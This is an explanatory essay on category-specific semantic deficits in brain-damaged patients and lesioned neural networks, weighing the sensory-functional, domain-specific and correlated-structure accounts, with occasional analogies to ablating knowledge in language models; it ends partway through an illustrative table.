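Researchers often select patients this way. Warrington and Shallice, for example, chose their four patients because they already suspected the pattern. *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?* (Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut, 2011) describes an investigation of 50 people with Broca's aphasia, a speech disorder caused by brain damage. The researchers wanted patients who did better with irregular past tenses than with regular ones, and only 10 of the 50 did. A report on one of those 10 would not have shown that the other 40 lacked this pattern. A researcher named Himmelbach told Scientific American for *Neuroscientists Can Stumble When They Make Conclusions from Examining Single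 Patients* that replication is also difficult, because another team is unlikely to find a patient with nearly the same characteristics.

Retesting the same patient shows that the scores are reliable but does not solve this problem, because a lesion that happened to harm one category will go on harming it. A network with fixed weights would give exactly the same result on the second test.

The location of the damage is more informative. The two broad patterns of loss usually follow damage to different areas, which is good evidence that chance alone doesn't decide which category a patient loses. This doesn't settle whether there are separate modules, because the location of the damage also predicted the usual loss in Plaut's network.

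### How defenders reply

Davies argues that neuropsychologists infer the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do, and never relied on a strict rule leading from double dissociations to modules. A double dissociation can make one theory more likely than another without proving it. In Davies's example, many psychologists in the 1960s thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient H.M., who could repeat a short list of digits but could not form new long-term memories, fitted that theory. Then Warrington and Shallice described K.F., who did very badly at repeating digits but learned new material normally. Theories with a second route into long-term memory explained both patients better.

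Critics nearly agree on this point. Nick Chater, who studied damage to artificial networks with Bullinaria, rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering the structure of the mind, but accepts that particular losses can count for or against particular theories. The two sides still disagree about how often separate modules are the best explanation, which depends on whether anyone has worked out another explanation for the particular losses.

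Bullinaria objects that double dissociations in networks often result from small size. The positive and negative contributions to a unit's total partly cancel out. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total, so removing one could change the output drastically. With 100 hidden units, hardly any were. Bullinaria and Chater found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew, with the same kind of item always lost first. Plaut's hidden layers had only ten units each, so chance may explain some of the unusual results, but it does not explain the main result, that damage in different places tended to cause different losses. Bullinaria accepts that result and disputes only whether the two places should be called modules.

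In *Lessons From Cognitive Neuropsychology for Cognitive Science* (2010), a reply to critics, Max Coltheart argues that the main aim of cognitive neuropsychology is to learn how the mind is organised, not the brain. On that view, a separate module need not occupy a separate piece of tissue. Physical separation matters more to anyone who wants to remove a capability from a network, because two abilities may work in distinct ways and still share most of their weights.

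### Controls for a damaged network

Researchers can settle many of these doubts more easily in a network than in a patient. Suppose they ablate some components and the network loses its ability in biology but not in chemistry. Four controls would help show whether those components have a special role in biology.

- **Scores before damage.** If the network was already worse at biology, a low score afterwards means less. Equal accuracy is not quite enough either. Bullinaria found that some correct answers have a wide margin and others are only just correct, and that damage destroys the narrow ones first. A graded measure, such as the loss on each text, can reveal the difference when accuracy cannot.

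- **Items matched for difficulty.** The match should include how often training presented each item. Bullinaria discusses a network that learned past tenses and, after damage, kept irregular verbs better than regular ones. Its training had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, which was enough to explain the result. By analogy, biology questions about rarely mentioned facts would be a poor comparison for chemistry questions about common ones.

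- **Random damage of equal size.** Researchers should remove the same number of components at random and measure the gap between biology and chemistry again. The original lesion is interesting only if its gap is larger than nearly all the random ones. The random lesions should also be of the same type, since the kind of damage can affect which category suffers.

- **Many repetitions.** Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, point out that most methods can damage a network to the same degree in many different ways, so researchers need to repeat the damage at each level and report the average. Juola and Plunkett's results are a reason to report the spread as well. Repeating the experiment on networks trained from different starting weights, as Malharin and colleagues did, also shows whether the result is peculiar to one network.

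## How could losing one kind of information look like losing one category?

Plaut's network could lose mainly concrete words or mainly abstract words, although it had no separate part for either. Warrington and Shallice had suggested a comparable explanation for J.B.R. in 1984: his illness might have destroyed one kind of information, and his knowledge of living things might have suffered most because it depended most on that kind.

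The sensory-functional account holds that people know living things mainly by how they look and artefacts mainly by what they are for. People tell a lion from a tiger or a leopard by whether its coat is plain, striped or spotted, and a strawberry from a raspberry by fine differences in colour, shape, size and texture. But jars, jugs and vases come in so many shapes that people tell them apart by what they hold. If the brain stores sensory and functional information in different places, damage to the sensory store should look like a loss of knowledge about living things, and damage to the functional store should look like a loss of knowledge about artefacts.

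The idea fits what researchers already know about the brain, which has different areas for the different senses and for movement. Farah and McClelland also cite a 1976 study by Goodglass and Baker, in which people with speech disorders after left-hemisphere damage had particular trouble connecting an object's name with a word for its use. V.E.R. and Y.O.T., who did worse with objects than with animals, had left-hemisphere damage too.

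### Gemstones, instruments and diseases

The account can also explain why J.B.R. lost knowledge of some nonliving things. Precious stones and cloths have only what Warrington and Shallice called a "generic" function, so knowing what a ruby is for does not distinguish it from an emerald. Researchers later extended the argument to musical instruments, since a violin and a trumpet are both for making music but look and sound different. The account also fits J.B.R.'s preserved knowledge of body parts, which are parts of living things but have obvious functions.

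Such arguments are easy to construct after the fact, so a measurement helps. Harley and MacAndrew, in *Defining words*, asked eleven people to define words from ten categories and counted the perceptual and functional features in the definitions. The table compares the ratios with what J.B.R. lost.

| Category | Perceptual features per functional feature | J.B.R.'s knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Foods | 6.65 | Mostly lost |
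| Animals | 5.48 | Mostly lost on most tests |
| Plants | 3.19 | Mostly lost |
| Gemstones | 2.34 | Mostly lost |
| Musical instruments | 2.06 | Mostly lost |
| Body parts | 1.13 | Mostly kept |
| Artefacts | 0.91 | Mostly kept |
| Vehicles | 0.72 | Mostly kept |
| Fabrics | 0.69 | Mostly lost |
| Electrical goods | 0.41 | Not tested as a category |

Fabrics are the only clear exception. People defined them mainly by their uses, yet J.B.R. had lost knowledge of most fabrics. The other categories fall in the order the account predicts, but the evidence is thin, because most people defined only half of the words and mentioned on average fewer than two perceptual features per word.

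Diseases, which J.B.R. had also mostly lost, are harder to explain. Warrington and Shallice thought that diseases could "perhaps" be understood in the same way as cloths and gemstones, but many diseases, such as diabetes, have no characteristic appearance. The account also has trouble explaining why he did well on weather and fairly well on earth formations, such as mountains. Neither category has a function, and people tell snow from hail by how they look and feel, so if anything he should have lost both categories. Warrington and Shallice concede that their distinction hardly applies to either one.

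Patient Y.O.T. had more trouble with small objects that people handle than with large man-made ones. A single division between sensory and functional information does not explain this difference, so Warrington and McCarthy later suggested that knowledge of each category draws on several sensory channels to different degrees. This account can fit more patients, but it is harder to refute unless researchers measure each channel's contribution independently.

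### Counting features in a dictionary

Before building a model, Farah and McClelland checked the assumption that living and nonliving things differ in this way. They gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the living things and objects that J.B.R. and S.B.Y. had tried to identify. Half of the students underlined every description of an item's appearance, and the other half underlined every description of what it does or is for.

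| | Visual descriptions per item | Functional descriptions per item | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 2.68 | 0.35 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Nonliving things | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.4 to 1 |

These results supported the assumption only for living things. Visual descriptions dominated their definitions, but also outnumbered functional ones in the definitions of nonliving things.

A short calculation shows why this difference could still produce opposite losses. Suppose that a thing has *r* visual features for every functional one, and that an injury destroys a fraction *d* of either its visual or its functional features. The thing then loses this share of all its features:

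after visual damage: *d* × *r* / (*r* + 1)

after functional damage: *d* / (*r* + 1)

Visual features make up 89 per cent of a living thing's total (*r* = 7.7) and 58 per cent of a nonliving thing's (*r* = 1.4). Destroying half of one kind of feature (*d* = 0.5) has the following effects.

| | Share of a living thing's features lost | Share of a nonliving thing's features lost |
|---|---|---|
| Half the visual features destroyed | 44% | 29% |
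| Half the functional features destroyed | 6% | 21% |

Living things lose more when visual information is damaged, and nonliving things lose more when functional information is damaged, although neither category has its own store. A single store cannot explain this crossover. The crossover can occur even if artefacts are not mainly functional, because the visual and functional shares of any item add up to 100 per cent, so the category with the larger visual share must have the smaller functional share. Any difference between the two categories' ratios of visual to functional information will therefore produce some crossover, but a small difference produces only a small one.

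### The network

J.B.R.'s test scores of 6 and 90 per cent are much further apart than the feature shares of 44 and 29 per cent, which do not measure performance directly. To see what would happen to performance, Farah and McClelland built a network with 24 units for an item's name, 24 for its picture and 80 for its meaning. Of the meaning units, 60 were visual and 20 functional, close to the ratio of 2.9 to 1 for all the definitions together. Connections ran in both directions within and between these groups, but none joined the name units directly to the picture units, so the network could name a picture only through the meaning units.

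The network learned ten living and ten nonliving things, each represented by a random pattern of +1s and −1s. Every item used all the name and picture units but only some of the meaning units. Living things had an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional features, and nonliving things had 9.4 and 6.7, which preserved the ratios from the dictionary. Nothing else in the network marked an item as living or nonliving.

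In each training trial, the network received a name or a picture, and activity passed between the units for ten cycles. The training procedure then compared the result with the correct pattern and adjusted the weights by the delta rule, which in its usual form is:

Δ*w* = ε (*t* − *a*) *x*

Here *x* is the activation of the sending unit, *a* is the activation of the receiving unit, *t* is the activation the receiving unit should have had, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. A weight changes most when the error is large and the sending unit is strongly active. Training went through all 20 names and 20 pictures 100 times. After each round, every weight shrank by 2 per cent, which kept individual weights from growing large and made the network rely on many connections. Relying on many connections makes a network more resistant to partial damage.

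The trained network made no errors. The researchers then damaged either the visual or the functional meaning units, destroying each unit in the chosen group with a probability of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 99 per cent. They repeated each lesion five times, each from the intact network, and tested all 20 items on naming and on matching a name to a picture. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19, so guessing would score 5 per cent.

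| Units destroyed | Visual damage: living, % correct | Visual damage: nonliving, % correct | Functional damage: living, % correct | Functional damage: nonliving, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 86 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| 60% | 70 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| 80% | 22 | 80 | 100 | 87 |
| 99% | 5 | 73 | 100 | 73 |

The feature counts explain much of this pattern. When 40 per cent of the visual units are gone, living things have lost about 35 per cent of their features, and the network gets 86 per cent of living things right. Nonliving things lose the same share of their features when 60 per cent of the visual units are gone, and the network gets 88 per cent of them right. Accuracy seems to depend mostly on how much of an item's pattern is left, whichever category it belongs to. However, after severe functional damage, nonliving things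 do slightly worse than their share of lost features would suggest.

Accuracy also falls slowly at first and then sharply. Destroying 80 per cent of the visual units removes 47 per cent of the features of nonliving things and 71 per cent of those of living things. That difference of 24 percentage points in lost features produces a 58-point difference in accuracy. A moderate difference in how much two categories depend on one kind of information can thus cause a loss that looks almost confined to one of them.

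The network's loss of nonliving things was milder than its loss of living things. Even with nearly all its functional units gone, it got 73 per cent of nonliving things right, because more than half of their features were visual. The patients V.E.R. and Y.O.T. also had milder losses of nonliving things than the worst losses of living things. The resemblance is encouraging but only partial, because both patients also made some errors with animals, while the network made no errors with living things after functional damage.

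Farah and McClelland tested four variants of the model to see whether the result depended on its details. One had half as much training, one had twice as much, and one was trained without shrinking the weights. The fourth had 40 visual and 40 functional units, and nonliving things now had twice as many functional features as visual ones. In every variant, visual damage did more harm to living things and functional damage did more harm to nonliving things. Damage had a much larger effect overall on the network trained without shrinking the weights.

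The damage looks less selective on a second measure, which compares the activity of the meaning units with the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scores 1. When nearly all the functional units were gone, the score was 0.36 for nonliving things and 0.40 for living things. Yet the network still got every living thing right when matching names and pictures, because the degraded pattern was close enough to pick out the right item from 20. Perfect accuracy on a spared category therefore does not show that the lesion left its representations intact.

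### How damage spreads to intact knowledge

Critics of the sensory-functional account pointed out that when J.B.R. failed to define a parrot, he did not mention that parrots can talk or that people keep them as pets. These facts have nothing to do with appearance, so a loss of visual information should have spared them. McClelland (1994), in *The Organization of Memory*, recalls that many people thought this objection devastating and that Warrington abandoned the account because of it.

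To test the objection, Farah and McClelland again damaged only the visual units, but this time measured activity in the functional units, which were all intact. With 40 per cent of the visual units gone, the match to the correct functional pattern was 0.84 for living things and 0.91 for nonliving things. With 99 per cent gone, it was 0.65 and 0.81. Visual damage had therefore impaired functional knowledge, especially of living things.

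The parts of a distributed representation support one another. Each functional unit adds up signals from many other units, and during training the weights adjusted to a total that included signals from the visual units. Without those signals, the total can be too small to activate the functional unit properly, even though the unit itself is undamaged. McClelland explains that the network keeps visual and functional features separate, but the knowledge needed to activate them lies in connections throughout the network, including those between the two groups.

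Living things suffer more because visual features make up a larger share of their meaning. On average, a functional feature of a living thing belongs to a pattern with about 17 other meaning features, 16 of them visual, so destroying 80 per cent of the visual units removes about three quarters of the features that could support it. A functional feature of a nonliving thing has about 15 others, nine of them visual, so the same lesion removes only half. The functional units also receive signals directly from the name or picture, which is probably why their activity weakened but did not vanish.

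The same explanation predicts that patients will lose less functional knowledge of living things than visual knowledge of them. Farah and McClelland describe one head-injured patient who fits this prediction. He scored outside the normal range only on visual knowledge of living things. On nonvisual questions, he scored average for nonliving things and below average for living things, and the gap between those two scores was larger than in any of 12 healthy people. Other patients fit less well, and the more common they are, the weaker the explanation is.

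### When the knowledge remains but a word cannot reach it

A further experiment concerned a patient whom McCarthy and Warrington described in 1988. He identified 94 per cent of living things and 98 per cent of nonliving things from pictures. When he heard their names instead, he identified 89 per cent of nonliving things but only 33 per cent of living things. When he heard the word "dolphin", he could say only that it was a fish or a bird, but when he saw a picture of one, he named it and explained that people train dolphins to jump out of the water. McCarthy and Warrington suggested that the brain might have a separate store for each combination of category and route, such as one for living things reached through words and another for living things reached through pictures.

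Farah and McClelland found a simpler explanation. They left all the units intact and cut only connections from the name units to the visual meaning units. With 80 per cent of these connections cut, the network was right for 30 per cent of living things and 66 per cent of nonliving things when given names, but it got everything right when given pictures. The knowledge was still in the network, but names could no longer activate enough of it.

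Cutting the remaining fifth of the connections reduced the score for named living things to zero but raised the score for named nonliving things from 66 to 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that those connections had been sending garbled signals that interfered with the intact route through the functional units. The rise is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, removing part of a pathway can harm a spared ability more than removing all of it.

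### Two possible sources of collateral damage

By analogy with this small network, removing one subject from a language model could harm another in two ways, even if no component serves both subjects equally. Suppose a developer tries to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses by ablating components that carry information about protein structure. The model would get worse at ordinary medicine to the extent that medicine relies on the same information. It might also fail to recall knowledge held in untouched components, if the ablated ones normally helped to activate it. For example, it might become worse at recalling how a virus spreads, though this has little to do with proteins.

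An observer who saw only the damaged network's poor test scores on functional knowledge of animals might wrongly conclude that the destroyed units had stored that knowledge, when they had only supported it. The difference matters for repair, because knowledge that has lost its support may come back if another source of activity replaces that support.

The amount of damage may matter too. Farah and McClelland note that distributed representations withstand small losses but fail when a large part of the pattern is missing. If a language model behaves similarly, a developer who removes slightly more each time could see little harm to other subjects at first and then a sudden loss.

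### What the designers built in

The network's designers supplied its features and the ratios that produced its selective losses. Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, defend the rival view that evolution gave the brain distinct systems for animate and inanimate things. They object that the students looked for what a thing "is for", which makes little sense for a tiger. The students' instructions also included what the thing does, but left out other nonvisual facts, such as where tigers live.

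Garrard, Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested this in *Prototypicality, Distinctiveness, and Intercorrelation* (2001) by collecting features from volunteers instead of a dictionary. Twenty people, with an average age of 67, completed sentences such as "an owl is", "an owl has" and "an owl can". The ratio of sensory to functional features was 2.03 to 1 for living things and 1.62 to 1 for nonliving things. At these ratios, destroying half the sensory features would remove 33 per cent of a living thing's features and 31 per cent of a nonliving thing's. Garrard and colleagues concluded that this difference was probably too small to produce category-specific losses in a similar network. When they also counted facts such as where an animal lives as nonsensory, their totals gave almost the same ratio for both categories, about 1.2 to 1.

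Their method is also biased, because "is" and "has" prompt more descriptions of appearance than "can" does. Counting features also treats them all as equally important, whereas Warrington and Shallice were concerned with those that distinguish an item from similar items. But when Garrard and colleagues looked only at distinguishing features, living things had no more sensory ones than nonliving things did. Any difference in the ratios is enough to produce the direction of the network's losses, but their large size depends on the dictionary figures, which may exaggerate the difference.

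Another limitation is that the network's vocabulary consisted of twenty random patterns, so its lion was no more similar to its tiger than to its hammer. It therefore cannot reproduce J.B.R.'s ability to say that a daffodil is a plant when he could say nothing more specific. The network also had no units for sound, touch or movement, which may matter for musical instruments and tools. Farah and McClelland expected that adding more kinds of information would change the size of the effects but probably not their direction. They also acknowledged that encephalitis, head injury and stroke may do more than destroy units, for example by making the surviving connections noisy.

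Later networks depend less on features that researchers choose by hand. *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* describes a network that learned directly from the pixels of pictures and reproduced several predictions of an earlier model of semantic memory, whose features were largely hand-coded. That earlier model is different from Farah and McClelland's, so the result doesn't show whether the selective losses in Farah and McClelland's model would also appear in a network that learned its own features.

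The most important assumption is the division between visual and functional units, which the designers built in before training. The experiments show that such a division is enough to produce category-specific losses, but not that the brain has one or that a network needs one to show these losses. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, used a network without this division, in which every meaning unit helped represent every item. Removing connections caused a general loss, while randomly distorting connection weights caused a category-specific one. Designers do not assign a language model's units to visual or functional groups either, so anyone applying the sensory-functional account to one would first need to check whether training has produced a comparable division.

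## Do the patients fit the sensory-functional account?

Farah and McClelland's network showed that a division between visual and functional information is enough to produce category-specific losses. Only patients can show whether the brain has such a division. If it does, three things should be true of them:

- Patients who have lost more visual than functional knowledge should do worse with living things than with artefacts.
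- Patients who do worse with living things should have lost more visual than functional knowledge.
- A loss of living things should cover animals and plants alike, because people know both mainly by how they look.

Mahon and Caramazza argue that patients have contradicted all three predictions. They rely heavily on the 2003 review by Capitani and colleagues, which they co-wrote. They favour the rival domain-specific account, so the review is not neutral. It does discuss every case individually, so readers can check its judgements.

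### Which cases can test the account

Capitani and colleagues asked which categories patients lose, and whether losing a category goes with losing one kind of knowledge. They reanalysed the published scores and found 79 cases with enough data to address these questions. Fewer than half of the reported cases gave results that made sense both statistically and theoretically.

Comparing kinds of knowledge takes still more data. The examiner has to ask about appearance (such as "Does a whale have legs?") and about other facts (such as "Are dogs domestic animals?"), for both living things and artefacts. The questions must also be about equally hard for healthy people.

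### Equal loss of visual and functional knowledge

In two of the cases that allowed this comparison, the patient's perceptual knowledge was worse than their functional knowledge, but only for living things. In eleven, the patient had lost both kinds of knowledge to about the same degree. The reviewers concluded that patients who lose knowledge of living things do not usually lose visual knowledge disproportionately. Even the two cases that support the sensory-functional account fit it imperfectly, because damage to a general visual store should also have impaired visual knowledge of artefacts.

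Capitani and colleagues add a caution about statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a patient still knows 20 per cent of the visual facts about animals and 50 per cent of the functional ones, and guesses whenever the answer to a yes-or-no question is missing. Guesses are right half the time, so the expected scores are:

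visual questions: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 60%

functional questions: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 75%

Guessing halves the gap, from 30 points to 15. With 30 questions of each kind, a standard statistical test would detect a 15-point gap only about one time in four. If all thirteen patients had a loss like this, tests of that size would detect it in about three of them, close to the two that the reviewers found. The eleven cases of equal loss are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. But if the tests were too small to detect a real difference, most of the eleven patients should still have scored somewhat lower on the visual questions, and pooling their results should reveal the difference.

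Supporters of the sensory-functional account also dispute the count. Gainotti cites six studies of patients who had impaired knowledge of living things and did show the predicted greater loss of visual knowledge. He acknowledges that Capitani and colleagues criticised the methods of some of these studies, and that Mahon and Caramazza challenged another.

Like Caramazza and Shelton, he finds it unclear what a "functional" fact about a wild animal would be. If examiners ask instead about facts such as where a lion lives, which most people learn from books or conversation, an equal loss of visual and "functional" knowledge may be weak evidence about the kind of functional knowledge that matters for tools.

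### Visual loss without a loss of living things

In 1998, Lambon Ralph and colleagues described a patient, I.W., who is harder for the account to explain. I.W. had lost more visual than functional knowledge and so should have done worse with living things, but was, if anything, worse with artefacts. Low statistical power is a less convincing explanation here, because any observed difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

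Defenders of the account can still reply that a patient's damage may have been too mild. In Farah and McClelland's network, a gap between categories appeared only with heavier damage, so a patient with a mild visual loss might also show no clear difference. This reply would fail for anyone with a severe visual loss, and it cannot explain a real disadvantage for artefacts.

### Animals against fruit and vegetables

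Of the account's predictions, a broad loss across living things fits the patients least well. Some patients, including E.W. and K.C., have lost much of their knowledge of animals but do better with fruit and vegetables. Others have a selective loss for fruit and vegetables. Capitani and colleagues concluded that living things form two independent categories, one for animals and one for fruit and vegetables, and that artefacts form a third.

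A single division between visual and functional information can hardly produce this pattern. The table shows why, using Harley and MacAndrew's ratios of perceptual to functional features.

| | Share of an animal's features lost | Share of a plant's features lost | Share of an artefact's features lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the perceptual features destroyed | 42% | 38% | 24% |
| Half the functional features destroyed | 8% | 12% | 26% |

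Animals and plants differ by only about four points, whichever kind of feature the injury destroys. An injury to the perceptual store that badly harms knowledge of plants should harm knowledge of animals slightly more. An injury to the functional store harms knowledge of plants more than knowledge of animals, but it harms knowledge of artefacts most. Neither injury would produce a patient who has trouble only with fruit and vegetables.

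### E.W. and the domain-specific account

Caramazza and Shelton based much of their case against the sensory-functional account on the patient E.W., who named animals much less well than other things. E.W. also did badly on spoken questions about animals, whether about their appearance or other facts, but answered the same types of question normally for everything else.

That last result is the hardest for the sensory-functional account to explain. Damage to a store of visual knowledge should reduce knowledge of what a hammer looks like as well as what a lion looks like, but E.W.'s visual knowledge was poor only for animals.

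E.W. also had difficulty telling drawings of real animals from drawings of made-up ones, but performed normally when the drawings showed objects. Psychologists usually take this task to measure stored knowledge of shapes, which a person uses before retrieving an object's meaning. A fault at that stage could explain some of E.W.'s failures with pictures, but it does not easily explain the failures with spoken questions about whether dogs are domestic animals. K.C. had a similar loss of knowledge about animals but was relatively good at the drawings task, so a patient can lose this knowledge without a serious fault in recognising animal shapes.

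Caramazza and Shelton argue that natural selection could have favoured dedicated brain circuits for recognising animals and plants, because ancestors who quickly recognised a predator or an edible plant were more likely to survive. Mahon and Caramazza list four such categories: animals, plants, other people and tools. On this view, damage to the circuit for animals should impair every kind of knowledge about animals but leave knowledge of plants intact, as it did in E.W.

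Patients who have selectively lost knowledge of other people also fit the account. One of them, A.P.A., had severe difficulty naming famous people but could still recognise faces, so poor face recognition alone does not explain the loss. Item difficulty is a poor explanation for category losses in general, because Hillis and Caramazza (1991) found opposite patterns in two patients, J.J. and P.S., on the same materials.

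In sighted people, part of the visual system along the underside of the brain responds more strongly to animals in some places and to nonliving things in others. In 2009, Mahon and colleagues scanned sighted adults and adults blind from birth and found the same preferences in the same regions in both groups. This division between categories therefore does not seem to require visual experience.

The findings in blind people do not show that the division itself is innate. Blind people learn the shapes of cups and dogs by touch, and the region might process shape from whichever sense supplies it. Brain scans also show where activity is stronger, but only damage can show whether a person's knowledge depends on that area. Gainotti calls these findings the main empirical support for inborn models but says they are still intensely debated.

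### What the domain-specific account leaves unexplained

J.B.R. lost knowledge of musical instruments, cloth and precious stones along with knowledge of living things, and no plausible evolutionary history would group these objects with living things. Defenders of the evolutionary account answer that brain injuries often damage neighbouring systems together. Mahon and Caramazza add that other patients have lost knowledge of living things but not of musical instruments, and that knowledge of body parts and knowledge of artefacts can also be impaired separately.

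Even so, badly matched test items do not explain every patient who has trouble with both musical instruments and living things. Gainotti cites a patient with a severe visual recognition disorder, studied by Masullo and colleagues. This patient made about as many errors on musical instruments as on animals, fruit and vegetables, and significantly more than on other artefacts. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for familiarity, frequency of use and how typical each item was of its category.

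J.P. is difficult for both accounts to explain. Siri, Kensinger and colleagues (2003) report in *Questioning the living/nonliving dichotomy* that he had herpes simplex encephalitis at 22 and then an operation on his left temporal lobe. He was severely impaired at naming and identifying fruit, vegetables and musical instruments, but often did well with animals and birds. A general loss of visual information should have affected animals too, and damage to a circuit for plant foods should have spared instruments. Siri and colleagues concluded that the brain organises knowledge by properties that living and nonliving things can share. However, his knowledge of animals was also impaired at some point in testing, which complicates the case.

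Experience seems to matter too. Almost all the published patients with a selective loss for fruit and vegetables were men, which Gainotti attributes to differences in what men and women of those generations knew best. This effect could be compatible with inborn circuits, since people who know more about a category may keep more of it after damage. But nobody predicted the difference from the domain-specific account.

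A more general weakness is that much of the argument for separate domains is evidence against the sensory-functional account. A patient who loses visual and functional knowledge of animals equally is a problem for that account, but doesn't show that the brain has a dedicated circuit for animals. The correlated-structure account, which explains category losses by how features overlap and occur together, can also allow for equal loss.

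### Finer sensory channels

Sensory theorists have responded by dividing "visual" and "functional" information more finely. Warrington and McCarthy had suggested that colour matters more for identifying fruit and vegetables than for identifying animals. If the brain stores knowledge of colour separately, damage to that store could take away knowledge of fruit but spare knowledge of animals.

Cree and McRae supplied data for this idea in 2003. They asked volunteers to list the features of many things and sorted them into nine kinds, including colour, visual motion, sound, taste and function. Animals stood out for the way they move, nonliving things for their functions, and fruit and vegetables for colour and taste. If the brain stores these kinds of information separately, a sensory account can in principle explain all three categories that Capitani and colleagues found.

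Mahon and Caramazza object that these features distinguish a fruit from an animal, a distinction patients can often still make. The relevant features are those that distinguish a daffodil from a tulip, and Cree and McRae's analysis was not designed to identify them.

Still, the colour version makes the new prediction that knowledge of colour and knowledge of fruit and vegetables should fail together. Mahon and Caramazza cite exceptions in both directions. Samson and Pillon described a patient with a selective loss of knowledge about fruit and vegetables but no disproportionate loss of colour knowledge. Other patients had lost knowledge of objects' colours but were no worse with fruit and vegetables than with other categories. These cases would not rule out a version based on taste, or on taste and colour together, but researchers would then have to test patients' knowledge of taste.

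In 2001, Borgo and Shallice argued that materials, drinks and edible substances resemble living things because people identify all of them by sensory qualities such as colour and texture. They reported that knowledge of these categories was lost along with knowledge of living things. J.B.R. fits this pattern, since he had also lost most of his knowledge of drinks and cloth. If both losses come from damage to the same sensory store, no patient should lose knowledge of living things but keep knowledge of the other three categories.

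Laiacona, Capitani and Caramazza (2003), in *Category-specific semantic deficits do not reflect the sensory/functional organization of the brain*, described a patient whose injury affected knowledge of animals and materials differently. A defender could reply that people identify animals more by shape and movement, and materials more by colour and texture, so an injury could damage one set of sensory channels and spare the other. This reply is plausible, but it abandons Borgo and Shallice's reason for grouping materials with animals. If defenders can add another sensory channel to explain each exception, the account will fit any patient and predict very little.

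Gainotti prefers a broader revision, which he calls the sensory-motor model. It draws on studies in which healthy people rated how much each sense, their own actions and verbal information contributed to their knowledge of different things. They rated vision as the main source for every category, including artefacts. After vision, they rated hearing, smell and other senses highest for living things, and actions highest for artefacts.

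These ratings undermine the original claim that vision matters most for living things and function for artefacts. Caramazza and Shelton also found evidence against it when they repeated Farah and McClelland's dictionary exercise but counted every kind of nonsensory fact. The balance of sensory and nonsensory descriptions did not differ significantly between living things and artefacts. If vision matters most for both, I.W.'s visual loss need not have harmed knowledge of living things more, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

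If the sensory-motor model is right, damage to areas that combine vision with the other senses should impair knowledge of living things, and damage to areas that combine vision with action should impair knowledge of artefacts. The usual lesion sites fit this prediction, and those in patients who lose knowledge of artefacts include areas involved in using the hands. But researchers knew about these sites before they worked out the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

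### Similar shapes and mutual support

Humphreys and Forde proposed a different explanation in 2001, based mainly on how much things resemble one another. A picture of a horse also partly activates stored knowledge of donkeys and cows, because they have similar shapes. To identify the horse, the brain has to go back for more visual detail. A hammer closely resembles fewer other things, so it needs less of this extra processing. Damage that weakens the process will therefore impair the identification of living things most, even if the brain has no separate store of knowledge about them.

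This predicts that patients should do better on living things with unusual shapes than on those with many lookalikes, and should do poorly on artefacts that resemble each other. *Is there Evidence of Specialised Semantic Subsystems from Normal Processing?* tested healthy people under time pressure and found strong effects of similarity but no significant advantage for living things. However, a study of healthy people cannot show that similarity causes the patients' losses.

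Patients such as J.B.R. and E.W., who fail even on tasks without pictures, are a difficulty for Humphreys and Forde's theory too. The theory can explain them if people recall an object's appearance even when they only hear its name, but this is less convincing when the question is whether dogs are domestic animals. The theory also doesn't obviously explain why some patients lose knowledge of animals and others of fruit and vegetables, since both categories contain many items that look alike.

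The remaining reply is mutual support, the process by which damage to visual units in Farah and McClelland's network also weakened intact functional units. On its own, mutual support predicts a smaller functional loss than visual loss. Test scores might still look equal if the patient is close to guessing on both kinds of question, or if the test is too short to detect the difference. If this reply is right, longer tests of less severely impaired patients should find a greater visual loss, along with some loss of visual knowledge about artefacts. E.W. answered normally about everything except animals, which counts against the prediction about artefacts, whatever the size of the functional loss.

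### Where the debate stands

The two sides have moved closer together since 1998. By 2009, Mahon and Caramazza argued that domain and sensory channel jointly constrain how the brain organises knowledge. Gainotti, on the other side, discusses innate connections between brain areas that could help bring together the information each category needs. In 2015 he judged that there was not yet enough evidence to choose between innate and experience-based models.

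Later experiments on faces have narrowed the question but not settled it. Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the brain regions that normally specialise in them, though they did develop regions for other categories. In 2020, Ratan Murty and colleagues found that people blind from birth had a region that responded selectively to faces when they felt 3D-printed models, in roughly the same place as in sighted people. Together, these results suggest that experience is necessary but need not be visual. They are compatible with inborn connections that make a region suitable for faces and experience that then trains it. Neither experiment tested whether damage to such a region would remove a person's knowledge of one category, which is what J.B.R. and E.W. lost.

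## Can shared features and the kind of damage decide which category suffers?

The sensory-functional account divides the brain by kind of information, and the domain-specific account by kind of thing. The correlated-structure account instead proposes that a single system stores all knowledge. Features tend to come in groups, so an animal with fur usually has legs and eyes too. If features that occur together support one another, damage spread evenly over the system may still harm one category more than another.

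### How features protect one another

When a network learns about many animals that have both legs and eyes, the two features come to support each other, as visual and functional features did in Farah and McClelland's network. If damage weakens one, the network can often use the other to recover it. Features that many things share therefore tend to survive, but they show only what class a thing belongs to. To identify a particular thing, the network needs features that few other things have. In *The Emergence of Semantic Categories from Distributed Featural Representations*, Greer, van Casteren and colleagues (2001) measure a feature's distinctiveness as 1 divided by the number of concepts for which people list it. A feature listed for one concept scores 1, and a feature listed for twenty scores 0.05.

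These invented feature lists show how the two categories might differ.

| Item | Features shared with the rest of its category | Distinguishing features |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Eyes, legs, fur, breathes, eats | Stripes |
| Leopard | Eyes, legs, fur, breathes, eats | Spots |
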